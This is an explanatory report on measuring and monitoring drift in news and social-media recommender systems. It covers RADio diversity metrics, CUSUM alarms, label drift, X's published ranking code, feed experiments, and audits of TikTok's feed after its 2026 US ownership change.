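In a list of five, a single public affairs story has a weighted share of 44% in first place and 9% in fifth. P\*(x) is the corresponding share of the comparison set. For a reader's history, recent articles count more, while a pool of available articles has no order and needs no weights. M(x) is the average of P\*(x) and Q\*(x). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

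JS = ½ Σ P\*(x) log₂[P\*(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q\*(x) log₂[Q\*(x)/M(x)]

where Σ means adding up over all categories and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, which gives a result in bits. The RADio score is the square root of JS. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. The square root makes it a true distance, so the direct route between two distributions is never longer than a detour through a third. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers first mix a tiny fraction, α, of each distribution into the other.

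Each norm needs its own categories and comparison set. Calibration compares a reader's recommendations with that reader's history, and fragmentation compares the news events recommended to random pairs of readers. The other three norms compare recommendations with the pool of available articles. The final score is the average of all the comparisons.

The researchers tried the formula on four modern recommenders and two simple ones, using six weeks of data from Microsoft's news site. A random selection had the highest divergence on all five norms, so a high score means little by itself.

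Some of the inputs were crude. To find "alternative voices", the software looked for named people without a Wikipedia page, so a village mayor counted as a minority voice and a famous minority politician didn't. The researchers call this "largely oversimplified." They also had no correct answers to check the labels against. The formula is also flawed because it treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party of the same size.

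### Revisions and objections

The original code was slow and hard to reuse, according to the notes to *RADio-* (2024), a simplified release. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) built the metrics into a wider toolkit for testing recommenders, so newsrooms no longer have to program the metrics themselves.

Other researchers have changed the metrics. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) switches off the rank weights and redefines alternative voices as the range of frames, or angles on a story, compared with the reader's history, so its alternative voices score no longer has anything to do with minorities. *D-RDW* (2025) presents a recommender designed for diversity that aims for large divergence from the underlying dataset. Under the participatory theory, large divergence in representation would be a failure. Two scores for the same norm are therefore comparable only if they use the same categories,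 comparison set, weights and desired direction.

Practitioners don't agree on the goal either. For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) asked twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, news organization and library to think aloud while choosing a diverse set of five from 15 items. The participants considered different aspects of the items and balanced them differently. The researchers doubt that a standard definition of diversity will ever emerge, and suggest that each organization explain clearly what it means by the term.

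In 2026 Vrijenhoek still described the metrics as theoretical, because nobody knew how much they would change what people read. One experiment with versions of the alternative voices norm had found at best small effects on readers' tolerance and political participation. The thesis also warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a newspaper rewarded its software for mentioning more parties, it might get articles that list every party without explaining any of them. The score is less vulnerable to this problem when it is used to flag possible problems, provided nobody is rewarded for keeping it low.

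### From a score to a drift monitor

In a hypothetical newspaper, public affairs falls from 40% to 30% of recommendations and everything else rises from 60% to 70%. Losing a quarter of public affairs coverage would alarm most editors. Yet the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two mixes is about 0.008 bits, and its square root is only 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer who expects trouble to start at 0.5 would see nothing wrong.

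The score also doesn't show whether a category's share rose or fell. A rise from 40% to 50% would produce a divergence of 0.007 bits, almost the same as the fall, so anyone reading the monitor needs to see each category's share alongside the divergence.

Averaging over readers, as RADio does, makes the change even harder to see. If every reader gets five items picked at random from a pool with 40% public affairs, only about 35% of the lists will contain exactly two such stories. Ignoring rank weights, the average score against the pool is about 0.16, even though the selection is fair. If the chance of picking a public affairs story drops to 30%, the average rises only to 0.18. To detect drift in the overall mix, it is better to combine all the lists before comparing them with the pool. The individual scores are still useful for detecting fragmentation, since the overall mix can stay at 40%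 while two-fifths of the readers get nothing but public affairs and the rest get none.

A single comparison can also miss a slow decline. Factories have long used a running sum, or CUSUM, in quality control to detect such declines. Each week, the method adds the shortfall from the baseline, minus a small allowance for ordinary variation, to the previous sum. If the result is below zero, the sum is reset to zero. In the next invented example, the baseline is 40%, the allowance is 1 percentage point, and the method signals a decline when the sum exceeds 5.

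| Week | Public affairs share | Shortfall minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 38% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 37% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 37% | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 36% | 3 | 8 |

The alarm sounds in week five, although the share was never more than 4 points below the baseline. Comparing each week with the one before would have shown no change larger than one point. However, because of the allowance, the alarm would never sound if the share settled at 39% for good.

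These settings would be far too sensitive for a small newspaper. With 210 recommended items a week, chance alone typically moves a 40% share by 3.4 points, and the monitor would give a false alarm about every three months. A newsroom that ran an equally sensitive monitor for each of 20 categories would get more than one false alarm a week and soon stop checking them. Raising the alarm level to 10 would lengthen the time between false alarms for one category to most of a year. In the example, it would delay the real alarm by only a week if the share stayed at 36%.

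The 210 items have to be different articles, because showing one article to 100,000 people gives no more evidence of which topics the software favors than showing it to a hundred. Elections and wars also move the weekly share more than chance does. The safest way to set the alarm level is to run the monitor on the past year's data and count the alarms. Using the selection ratio or the gap between page and pool, instead of the raw share, prevents alarms caused only by a change in supply.

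### Isolating the system's part

The quickest way to look for the cause of an alarm is a replay, in which the newsroom runs an old model on today's articles and readers, as with the March system in the court-reporting example. The FD did something similar to estimate accuracy. For each day, it simulated how the model trained on clicks up to the day before would have ranked the articles.

A replay takes little effort if the newsroom has kept its old models and their data. But the FD's models relied heavily on authors and tags, and a model from March has no data on a reporter who joined in June. Some of the difference between the old model's list and the new one's could come from such missing data rather than from a change in what the recommender favors. A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the old model's choices. The FD's accuracy score was 0.71 in the simulation and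 only around 0.5 in the later live test, though the readers and the season were different too.

Keeping a random group of readers on a frozen version solves the second problem, because real people respond to it. The FD's experiment had the necessary random assignment but lasted only about ten days. For a longer test, the newsroom has to decide what to freeze. If it freezes the trained model, readers in the group get worse recommendations each month. If it freezes only the design and keeps retraining, the recommendations stay usable, but drift from retraining affects both groups, so comparing them won't reveal it. Running both versions, with the frozen model used only for short periods, would separate drift caused by retraining from drift caused by design changes. Neither version measures the feedback loop through the news desk, since both groups read articles that editors commissioned with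 the whole audience's clicks in mind.

In the third method, several editors each choose from the day's full pool without seeing the software's ranking or one another's choices. This avoids the flaw in the VG comparison, where the software could choose only from what the editors had left. The editors' disagreement also gives a normal range. If six editors give public affairs anywhere from 34% to 46% of their places, a recommender at 38% is within that range and one at 30% is not. The Dutch practitioners chose so differently that the range may be wide, and a panel of two would be nearly useless. Editors' time is expensive, so a newsroom would probably accept at most a monthly session, plus an extra one after each alarm.

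### When the labels drift

All these methods depend on knowing which articles count as public affairs. At the FD, editors entered each article's section in the publishing system. Labeling viewpoints, emotional tone and minority voices usually requires software, and newsrooms are increasingly interested in using a language model for this. If the supplier updates that model, the measured share can change even when the page hasn't.

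In another invented example, public affairs stories make up exactly 40% of recommendations all year. The first version of the labeling model correctly labels 95% of these stories and mislabels 5% of other stories as public affairs, so the monitor shows 41%. An updated version correctly labels 80% and mislabels 2%, so the monitor drops to 33% and soon raises a false alarm. A looser labeling model can cause the opposite error by hiding a real decline, which is worse because nobody investigates it.

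A few hundred hand-labeled articles offer some protection. The newsroom tests every new labeling model on them before using it, then relabels the baseline period so that the same model labels both periods. Using the same model for the pool and the recommendations also helps, because many of its errors then affect both shares and largely cancel out in the selection ratio.

A fixed set doesn't help when the meaning of a category changes. Ekstra Bladet's staff had long considered drones a niche topic, but after drones appeared over Copenhagen, any story about them was breaking news. A model that still labeled them "niche" would have been consistent but wrong. The staff thought a list of important topics would solve this, but one of them said that "in Ekstra Bladet, nobody will do that" and others suggested using AI. Vrijenhoek points out that they also wanted to understand the metrics fully,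 which a language model's labels would make harder. The thesis recommends testing such models carefully first, since they can spread stereotypes and don't apply cultural values consistently.

### Why newsrooms still count clicks

Measuring clicks and subscriptions requires no labelled data, and everyone on staff understands the results. An 80% rise in click-through is easier to defend in a budget meeting than a divergence of 0.089. Van Es and Nguyen found in the Netherlands that business pressure can outweigh developers' own regard for journalistic values.

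Academic research has done little to shift attention toward editorial norms, and often tests recommenders only for accuracy. Researchers without an industry partner have to use public datasets, which commercial publishers released mainly to improve click prediction. According to Vrijenhoek, the most common ones cover a few weeks each, and none includes a national election.

In four workshops, editors, developers and business staff at Ekstra Bladet were able to design their own measures. They wanted a topic mix that matched the newspaper as a whole, hard news near the top of the page, few outdated articles, and some paywalled articles because those earn money. They did not want equal space for political parties, which one participant said was not the newspaper's job. The newspaper's norms therefore did not come from the theories of democracy, although the divergence formula suited several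 of the measures its staff chose.

When the researchers returned with working versions, the participants mostly read the charts correctly but weren't confident in their ability to do so. They also rejected their own division into hard and soft news as a measure of newsworthiness once they saw it applied. One participant asked "But what could I do then?" about a bad figure, and wanted to watch the figures alongside familiar site statistics for a long time before acting on them.

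The participants suggested trying a change on a small group of readers first and watching the effect on traffic. If the newspaper also kept a small group of readers on the old version after each launch, it would have a control group for detecting drift.

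## X: from written ranking rules to a learned model

Outside researchers can't keep some users of the social network X on an old version of its recommender, as Ekstra Bladet could with its readers, but they have two partial substitutes. X publishes some of the code behind "For You," its default feed, and it lets users switch to "Following," a chronological feed of posts from accounts they have chosen. Since Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in late 2022, its engineers have replaced many hand-written ranking rules with a model that learns from what users do, so reading the code now reveals less about what the feed favors.

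### What X has published

When Musk released the first code in March 2023, he said it would let any interested person determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The 2023 system already used a trained model to predict reactions, but its engineers had added many adjustments by hand. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the system multiplied the score of a paying account's post by 4 for the account's followers and by 2 for everyone else. The rule was questionable, but anyone who could read the code could find it. For a reader who followed neither author, it would rank a paying account's post with a base score of 0.08 above an unpaid account's post with a base score of 0.15.

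In January 2026 X released the code for a rewritten system. X (2026) describes it in the documentation for a May update. The software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the network for posts that match the user's interests. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, then uses the user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a given post. As in 2023, the post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. Predicted likes and reposts raise the score, while predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower it.

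X adapted the transformer's code from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. The ranking model learns from users' actions, so changing the Grok chatbot's instructions would not in itself change how the feed ranks posts.

X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics," but people still choose the weights, the filters and a few final adjustments. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so its scores can't account for the balance of the page. The documented steps that process several posts together address repeated authors and duplicates, not one-sided topics or opinions. Impartiality was hard to build into the BBC's recommenders for much the same reason.

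The ranking depends on the reaction weights and on the model's learned parameters, a far larger set of numbers that training produces. The table shows what the first four main releases contained.

| Release | Code | Reaction weights | Trained ranking model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Large parts | In a companion repository | No | No |
| September 2025 | Large parts, including old code that no longer runs | Placeholders of 0 | No | No |
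| January 2026 | Core of the rewritten system | Withheld "for security reasons" | No | No |
| May 2026 | Adds a version that outsiders can run from start to finish | Not in the documentation | A small version | No |

In August 2026 X again published reaction weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the updated code, takes its title from one of them. Outsiders can use published weights to check claims about the formula. For example, Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets in 2023, but under the 2023 weights a reply was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets.

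The weights don't show what score a real post would get, because that depends on the full trained model's forecasts. The small model from May can demonstrate the process, but it may not rank posts as the full one does. Li and Gao trained their own transformer for their experiments and note that it does not reconstruct X's, which also uses sequences of each user's past actions. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

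Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 code by starting from the finished feed and tracing each decision back to its source. In 13 places, they reached something X had not released. For instance, they could see that Grok labeled posts as "spam" or "low quality," but not the criteria for either label. Another label recorded whether a post leaned left or right. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics. Nothing in the release contradicts that, though unpublished systems might use the label too. The researchers also found 36 references to settings in old code that no longer runs. An auditor who overlooked this could accuse X of using rules it had abandoned.

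The code is even less useful for detecting drift, because X rarely publishes it. In 2023 Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the first repository received only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that Musk promised a new release every four weeks from January 2026. The next update in X's documentation came almost four months later. Comparing the two versions shows how they differ, but not when each change took effect or whether X made and reversed others in between.

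Musk presented the January release as a victory for transparency and said that "no other social media companies do this." Engadget agrees that X is the only major network to publish parts of its recommendation code. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the releases give a "pretense" of transparency because nobody can use them to audit the feed. A former Twitter executive had similarly told Fortune (2023) that code without the training data was mostly "smoke and mirrors." Bekavac and Mayer could at least list which missing items to request, but the releases are too incomplete to show what the feed favors.

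### When values change without a code change

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argues that the feed's political slant has moved from the code into the trained model. In the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he reasons that populist and right-wing posts attract many reactions because they provoke agreement or outrage. A model trained to predict reactions will learn to promote such posts, so Musk no longer has to tell programmers to favor them.

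This could happen under the August weights. Suppose the model gives a user a 1% chance of replying to an angry post about immigration. After retraining on a month of heated arguments, it puts the chance at 3%. With a reply weight of 5.0, the post's score rises by 0.10. With a like weight of 0.5, the chance of a like would have to rise by 20 percentage points to add as much. The feed now favors such posts more, although neither the code nor the reaction weights have changed.

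This is a plausible account of how the feed could drift, but Wiedemann did not test the 2026 model. The difference from 2023 is one of degree, since the older model also learned from reactions. Wiedemann says earlier code openly favored Musk's posts and Republicans, but the explicit boosts that Bekavac and Mayer describe went to paying accounts and content creators.

X's staff found one unintended effect. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then head of product, announced that data on mutual follows had been "missing from the algo." According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), Bier said that users therefore saw fewer friends in their replies, which felt like a "battleground." If nobody had decided to show people fewer replies from friends, this was value drift. The May documentation already listed mutual-follow data among the inputs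 the software retrieves, but the ranking may not have used that data, or may have used it for something else. Either way, someone who relied on the documentation would have assumed that the feed took friendships into account.

X responded with another hand-written rule. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said the company multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts and that this reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. He gave no data and no definition of ragebait, so nobody outside X can check the claim.

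### Seven weeks on a different feed

Researchers can test the feed without its code by comparing what people see, and what they come to believe, with the algorithm on and off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned them to For You or Following. They paid participants to stay on that feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

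Participants could also install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both feeds; 784 people ran it at the start and 599 at the end. Software classified the posts, and people checked its labels. The table gives the average share of posts in each category. The categories overlap because some describe a post's politics and others the type of account.

| Posts | Following (chronological) | For You (algorithmic) | Ratio |
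|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |

The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts, but liberal posts still outnumbered them almost two to one. It had a much larger effect on news outlets, whose share of posts fell from about 27% on Following to 11% on For You.

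These ratios are not selection ratios, because Following isn't the candidate pool. For You also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow. If those accounts are more conservative on average, even a random choice from the larger pool would raise the conservative share. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole For You system, without separating the pool's contribution to the tilt from the ranking's.

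About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Among these 1,206 people, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and gave somewhat more priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

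The switch had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one. The effect on attitudes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this.

### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

The other 3,759 participants started on the algorithmic feed. After the experiment, the political attitudes of those who switched to the chronological feed differed by only 0.02 standard deviations from those of participants who stayed. The group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the group that started on the chronological feed, so the researchers would very probably have detected a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

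Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry largely to the accounts people follow. Of the participants who started on Following, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on Following. The increase was clearest for conservative activists. But when people switched the algorithm off, they did not follow noticeably fewer such accounts, so they kept getting posts from accounts they may have first found through For You.

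This means the Following feed isn't a fixed baseline either. After seven weeks, posts from conservative accounts made up roughly 24% of the chronological feeds of people who had been using the algorithm, compared with 15% for people who had not. If Following shifted this much while For You stayed at 25% conservative, the ratio between them would fall from 1.67 to 1.04. To an auditor comparing the two feeds, the algorithm would appear to have lost nearly all of its tilt, when users had actually moved toward it by following a more conservative mix of accounts.

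The asymmetry also changes how to read the 2020 election experiment that moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This matches what happened on X when people switched the algorithm off. The experiment did not test what happens when people first switch to Meta's algorithms, so it doesn't rule out that the algorithms had already influenced those users. Alternatively, Meta's feeds may have had less influence than X's.

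The explanation based on followed accounts is convincing but incomplete. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but these users may have differed in ways no survey recorded, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. No participant switched the algorithm on and later off again. An experiment in which the same people did both would directly test whether the effect lasts.

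If the effect does last, correcting drift late will undo only part of it. A newspaper might discover in September that its recommender has drifted since March, and restore the March model. By then, its readers would have followed new topics and signed up for alerts, and the restored model would base its forecasts on six months of clicks that the drifting model helped to produce. The newspaper would also need a copy of the March reader profiles, or at least a record of which topics each reader had begun to follow because of a recommendation. It could then ask readers whether they still wanted those topics, since deleting them without asking would also remove choices that readers are happy with.

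### An old tilt or a new one?

Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds over a single summer, so their content data show a standing bias rather than drift. They cite research which found that the feed algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already gave priority to right-wing content before Musk bought the company. Bekavac and Mayer mention that Twitter's own study found more amplification of the mainstream right than of the left in six of seven countries. These findings suggest that Musk didn't create the bias, but it could still have grown under his ownership. To find out, researchers would need the same measure for the same kinds of users before and after the purchase.

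Some researchers have tested for change more directly by looking for a break in engagement on X around July 2024, when Musk endorsed Trump. If certain accounts suddenly get more views than their earlier trend predicts, something changed at about that time, but it may not have been the algorithm. An assassination attempt on Trump the same day as the endorsement made millions of people more interested in both men. Comparing likes with views could help separate the two explanations. If X pushed the posts to people who cared less about them, likes per view would probably fall, whereas greater public interest would tend to keep that ratio steady or raise it. Checking the same accounts on another network would help too. But even a clear break that occurred only on X wouldn't show whether somebody had ordered it.

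A more recent audit used AI agents instead of human participants. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that For You amplified right-leaning posts relative to Following, but not left-leaning ones. It also amplified toxic posts by 39% overall and by 80% for left-leaning users, with no significant effect for right-leaning users. The political tilt is in the same direction as in 2023, which suggests continuity, but the effect sizes aren't comparable because the agents differ from YouGov's participants and the two projects labeled posts differently.

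*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study concerning anger, drew the most attention in August 2026. The researchers collected both feeds from 715 American users and compared the values expressed in the posts with those the users said they held. According to 404 Media, posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, while the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. People mostly liked and reposted content they agreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disliked, and the algorithm seemed to learn a great deal from those replies. The researchers write in Stuff that the amplified content was over four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans.

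Users may not want this content even though they react to it. An earlier experiment, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that people were less likely to prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected.

Epstein and colleagues describe "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment," and Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the feed "drifts" from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior. Both descriptions imply change over time, but the researchers collected the feeds in September and October 2024 and did not run an experiment. Their data are consistent with a feedback loop, though they would have had to follow the same users for longer to show that the mismatch was growing. The feeds also predate the January 2026 release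 and Bier's correction for friends' posts, so the study can't show how strongly X promotes angry posts now.

### Re-ranking the feed from outside

Researchers can change what volunteers see on X without the company's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, explains that a browser extension can modify a platform's pages once a participant installs it and gives permission. The extension can read the posts X has selected, have a model classify them, and reorder them on the screen. If researchers randomly assign half the volunteers to see the new order, an update by X during the study will reach both halves, so researchers are unlikely to mistake its effect for that of the re-ranking.

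One team used this method on posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues report that moving such posts up or down within the algorithmic feed affected people's affective polarization, while switching between For You and Following in their own experiment did not. The results are compatible because switching feeds changes the amount of news, entertainment and activism all at once, whereas the extension targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents. An organization that wants to correct a particular harm therefore has a reason to change the ranking of the harmful content before abandoning ranking altogether.

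Users can also correct a feed to fit their own values instead of a researcher's idea of a good feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested the system with adjustable weights for 19 values in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. Participants produced feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could also become echo chambers. For example, a user who gave no weight to tolerance might see little that encouraged it.

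An extension that only reorders posts can't restore what X has left out. If For You supplies 11 news posts where Following would have supplied 27, the extension can move those 11 to the top but can't add the other 16. Stray and colleagues let some of their extension's alternative feeds add posts, which avoids this limit but requires another source of posts. A browser extension also doesn't change what people see in X's phone app.

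Whoever runs the extension also makes editorial choices. A classifier that demotes anti-democratic statements might also demote a news report that quotes one, and the classifier's standards can shift when its supplier updates it. To detect either problem, the researchers could save X's original order and the order the user saw. If enough volunteers kept the extension for a year, the saved originals would also provide a dated record of For You, which X's occasional code releases do not.

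## TikTok in the United States: testing for change after new owners took over

In January 2026 a new company took control of TikTok in the United States, so researchers knew when to start looking for a change in its recommendations. People mostly watch TikTok's short videos through the For You feed, where software picks each video. Users can influence the feed by liking or sharing. TikTok is harder to observe than X because outsiders see little more than public counts of views and reactions.

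New owners took over after a 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up the American app or face a ban. Lawmakers feared that China's government could use the recommendation algorithm to shape what Americans watch.

### Who controls the algorithm

The new company is called the TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15%, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1%. Americans have a majority on the seven-member board, which also includes TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew.

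The companies divided the work as follows.

| Task or right | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the algorithm's intellectual property | ByteDance, which licenses a copy to the joint venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm on US user data | The joint venture |
| Reviewing the source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Hosting the algorithm and US user data | Oracle's US cloud |
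| Rules on content and moderation | The joint venture |
| Advertising, marketing and e-commerce | TikTok's global business, through its US entities |

The license is the most disputed part. The 2024 law ruled out cooperation with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. In a letter to the venture's chief executive, Senator Markey (2026) called the license exactly the kind of relationship Congress had wanted to end. The Trump administration maintains that the venture operates the algorithm and that trusted American partners monitor it, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, writes that the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years earlier.

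Markey also asked whether ByteDance handed over its code once or continues to oversee it. If ByteDance still supplies updates, a change in the feed could come from ByteDance or the venture. To detect drift, the venture would then need a log of both the updates it received and the changes it made.

### The outage of January 25

Within days of the takeover on January 22, users complained that TikTok was suppressing political videos. Some said they could not post criticism of President Trump or of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or that such posts got no views. Others suspected the company of hiding videos about the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis. Some said they saw much less politics on For You. There were also reports that TikTok blocked the word "Epstein" in private messages. Many blamed Oracle's Larry Ellison, an ally of Trump. California's governor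 called for an investigation (NHPR, *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, 2026).

Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven co-authors tested these claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They used data on more than 100,000 public videos and searched descriptions and metadata for "ICE," "Alex Pretti," "Renee Good" (a woman whom an ICE agent had killed that month), "Trump" and "Epstein." For comparison, they tracked "recipe" and "Oscar." They counted new posts from January 1 to 29 and added up the views for each keyword.

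Posts on every topic, including recipes, fell to almost zero on January 25. TikTok reported a server outage that began around four that morning. Posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Views of political and nonpolitical posts also plunged, then began to rebound. Guinaudeau and his co-authors concluded that the outage explained the fall better than censorship did. A winter storm had cut power across much of the East and South, and three Oracle data centers in Virginia were in its path. The storm makes TikTok's explanation more plausible, but the drop in recipe posts would support it on its own.

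The users' suspicion was reasonable given what they could see. Someone who posted a video about ICE that morning and got no views could not have known that a cook in Ohio had the same problem.

### Recipes as a control

This method works for any recommender. The researcher picks some topics that the suspected cause should affect and others that it shouldn't, then checks whether and when the two groups diverge. Suppose videos about ICE normally get 10 million views a day and recipes get 20 million. An outage that cuts both by 95% leaves 0.5 million and 1 million, so the ratio of ICE to recipe views stays at 0.5. If recipes then return to 20 million but ICE videos only to 7 million, the ratio drops to 0.35. The outage cut both topics equally, so it doesn't explain why ICE videos have lost 30% relative to recipes.

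Timing is a second check. The fall came three days after the takeover and ended the next day, with the new owners still in charge. Owners who wanted less politics could have waited three days to act, but they would have had little reason to block recipes too, or to restore everything so soon.

Apart from any change to the feed, the comparison topics have to respond to events in roughly the same way as the suspect ones. Recipes don't meet this requirement, because people cook every week, while public interest in ICE rose and fell with events in Minneapolis. If interest in ICE doubled and the feed halved the reach of ICE videos, the videos would still get 10 million views and the ratio would still be 0.5. To detect this, a researcher could track the same keywords on another platform, much as Reuning's team compared local parties' posts on and off Facebook. It would be suspicious if views of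 ICE videos doubled elsewhere but stayed flat on TikTok.

Keywords also don't distinguish critical videos from supportive ones. If half the views of ICE videos go to critical ones and the feed cuts those views by 20%, the total falls by 10%, which is easy to miss in a busy news week. If the feed also raises views of supportive videos by 20%, the total doesn't change. Guinaudeau and his co-authors acknowledge that they could not rule out such a swap, or the suppression of a small number of posts. They had no access to private messages and could not see anyone's For You feed directly, so they asked readers to donate their data.

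Guinaudeau told the American broadcaster NPR that researchers had no way to check what TikTok says about changes to its algorithm. He thought that outsiders could spot a massive change, such as the disappearance of all political videos, but that detecting a subtle one was nearly impossible. A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had not changed the algorithm since the takeover. If she was right, the January data would look normal even if the new owners changed the algorithm later.

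### Half a million readings, a few dozen accounts

A later test looked at which side a video was on. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) followed 67 accounts from April 3 to 28, chosen from both sides of three topics: immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. Every hour they recorded each recent video's views and reactions, for a total of 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

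The difference in reach disappeared when the researchers compared accounts instead of hourly readings. When they treated every reading as separate evidence, they calculated that chance would produce such a large difference less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ tries. But a video's count is nearly the same from one hour to the next, so the 173,050 readings on the three topics contained about as much information as 960 independent videos, and a few dozen accounts had posted the videos.

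They demonstrated the problem by assigning political sides to the accounts at random, so that no real difference could exist. The hourly analysis still found a significant difference 95% of the time, while the account analysis did so about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%. A newsroom would make the same mistake if it saved its front page every hour and counted a court story that stayed up for twelve hours as twelve stories. Its drift monitor would then find significant changes almost everywhere.

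The account analysis is sounder but can't detect small effects. It uses Cliff's delta, which is the share of pairs in which an account from one side has greater reach than its counterpart, minus the share in which it has less. For Trump the delta was 0.08, so the pro-Trump account had greater reach in about 54% of pairs. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.34 to 0.49, corresponds to between 33% and about 75% of pairs. Ibrahim and Girmay say they found no evidence of moderate-to-large suppression and that their intervals rule it out. The intervals do rule out very large effects, but the data would fit a feed in which the pro-Trump account had greater reach in 70% of pairs, which most people would call at least a moderate effect.

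The sample included only eleven accounts with videos about immigration enforcement, the subject of many complaints in January, which is too few to support any conclusion. The view counts were also worldwide totals, while the joint venture runs only the American feed. If half of an account's views come from abroad, a 20% cut in its American views lowers the total by only 10%.

Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view than opposing accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay think this fits an enthusiastic audience better than it fits suppression, although a platform could also demote videos that provoke strong reactions. They lacked the same measurements from before the takeover, so they could not test whether anything had changed.

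### Accounts trained to be partisan

View counts combine the effects of millions of people's choices and the software's recommendations. To see what the software recommends to a particular kind of user, researchers can run a sock-puppet audit, in which they set up controlled accounts and record what the platform shows them. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, reports the largest such audit of TikTok. The team ran it while ByteDance was still in full control.

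Each week from late April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones set to locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. In each state, three accounts were Democratic and three Republican. Three more in Georgia had no political training. PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election* reports that every account had a stated age between 22 and 24.

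*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes the procedure. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with its party. For the next six days, it watched the videos recommended on its For You page, in batches of ten with an hour's break after each. The researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and compared the same number of recommendations from each. They discarded pairs with fewer than 150 videos per account. Of 567 attempts, 323 met their standards.

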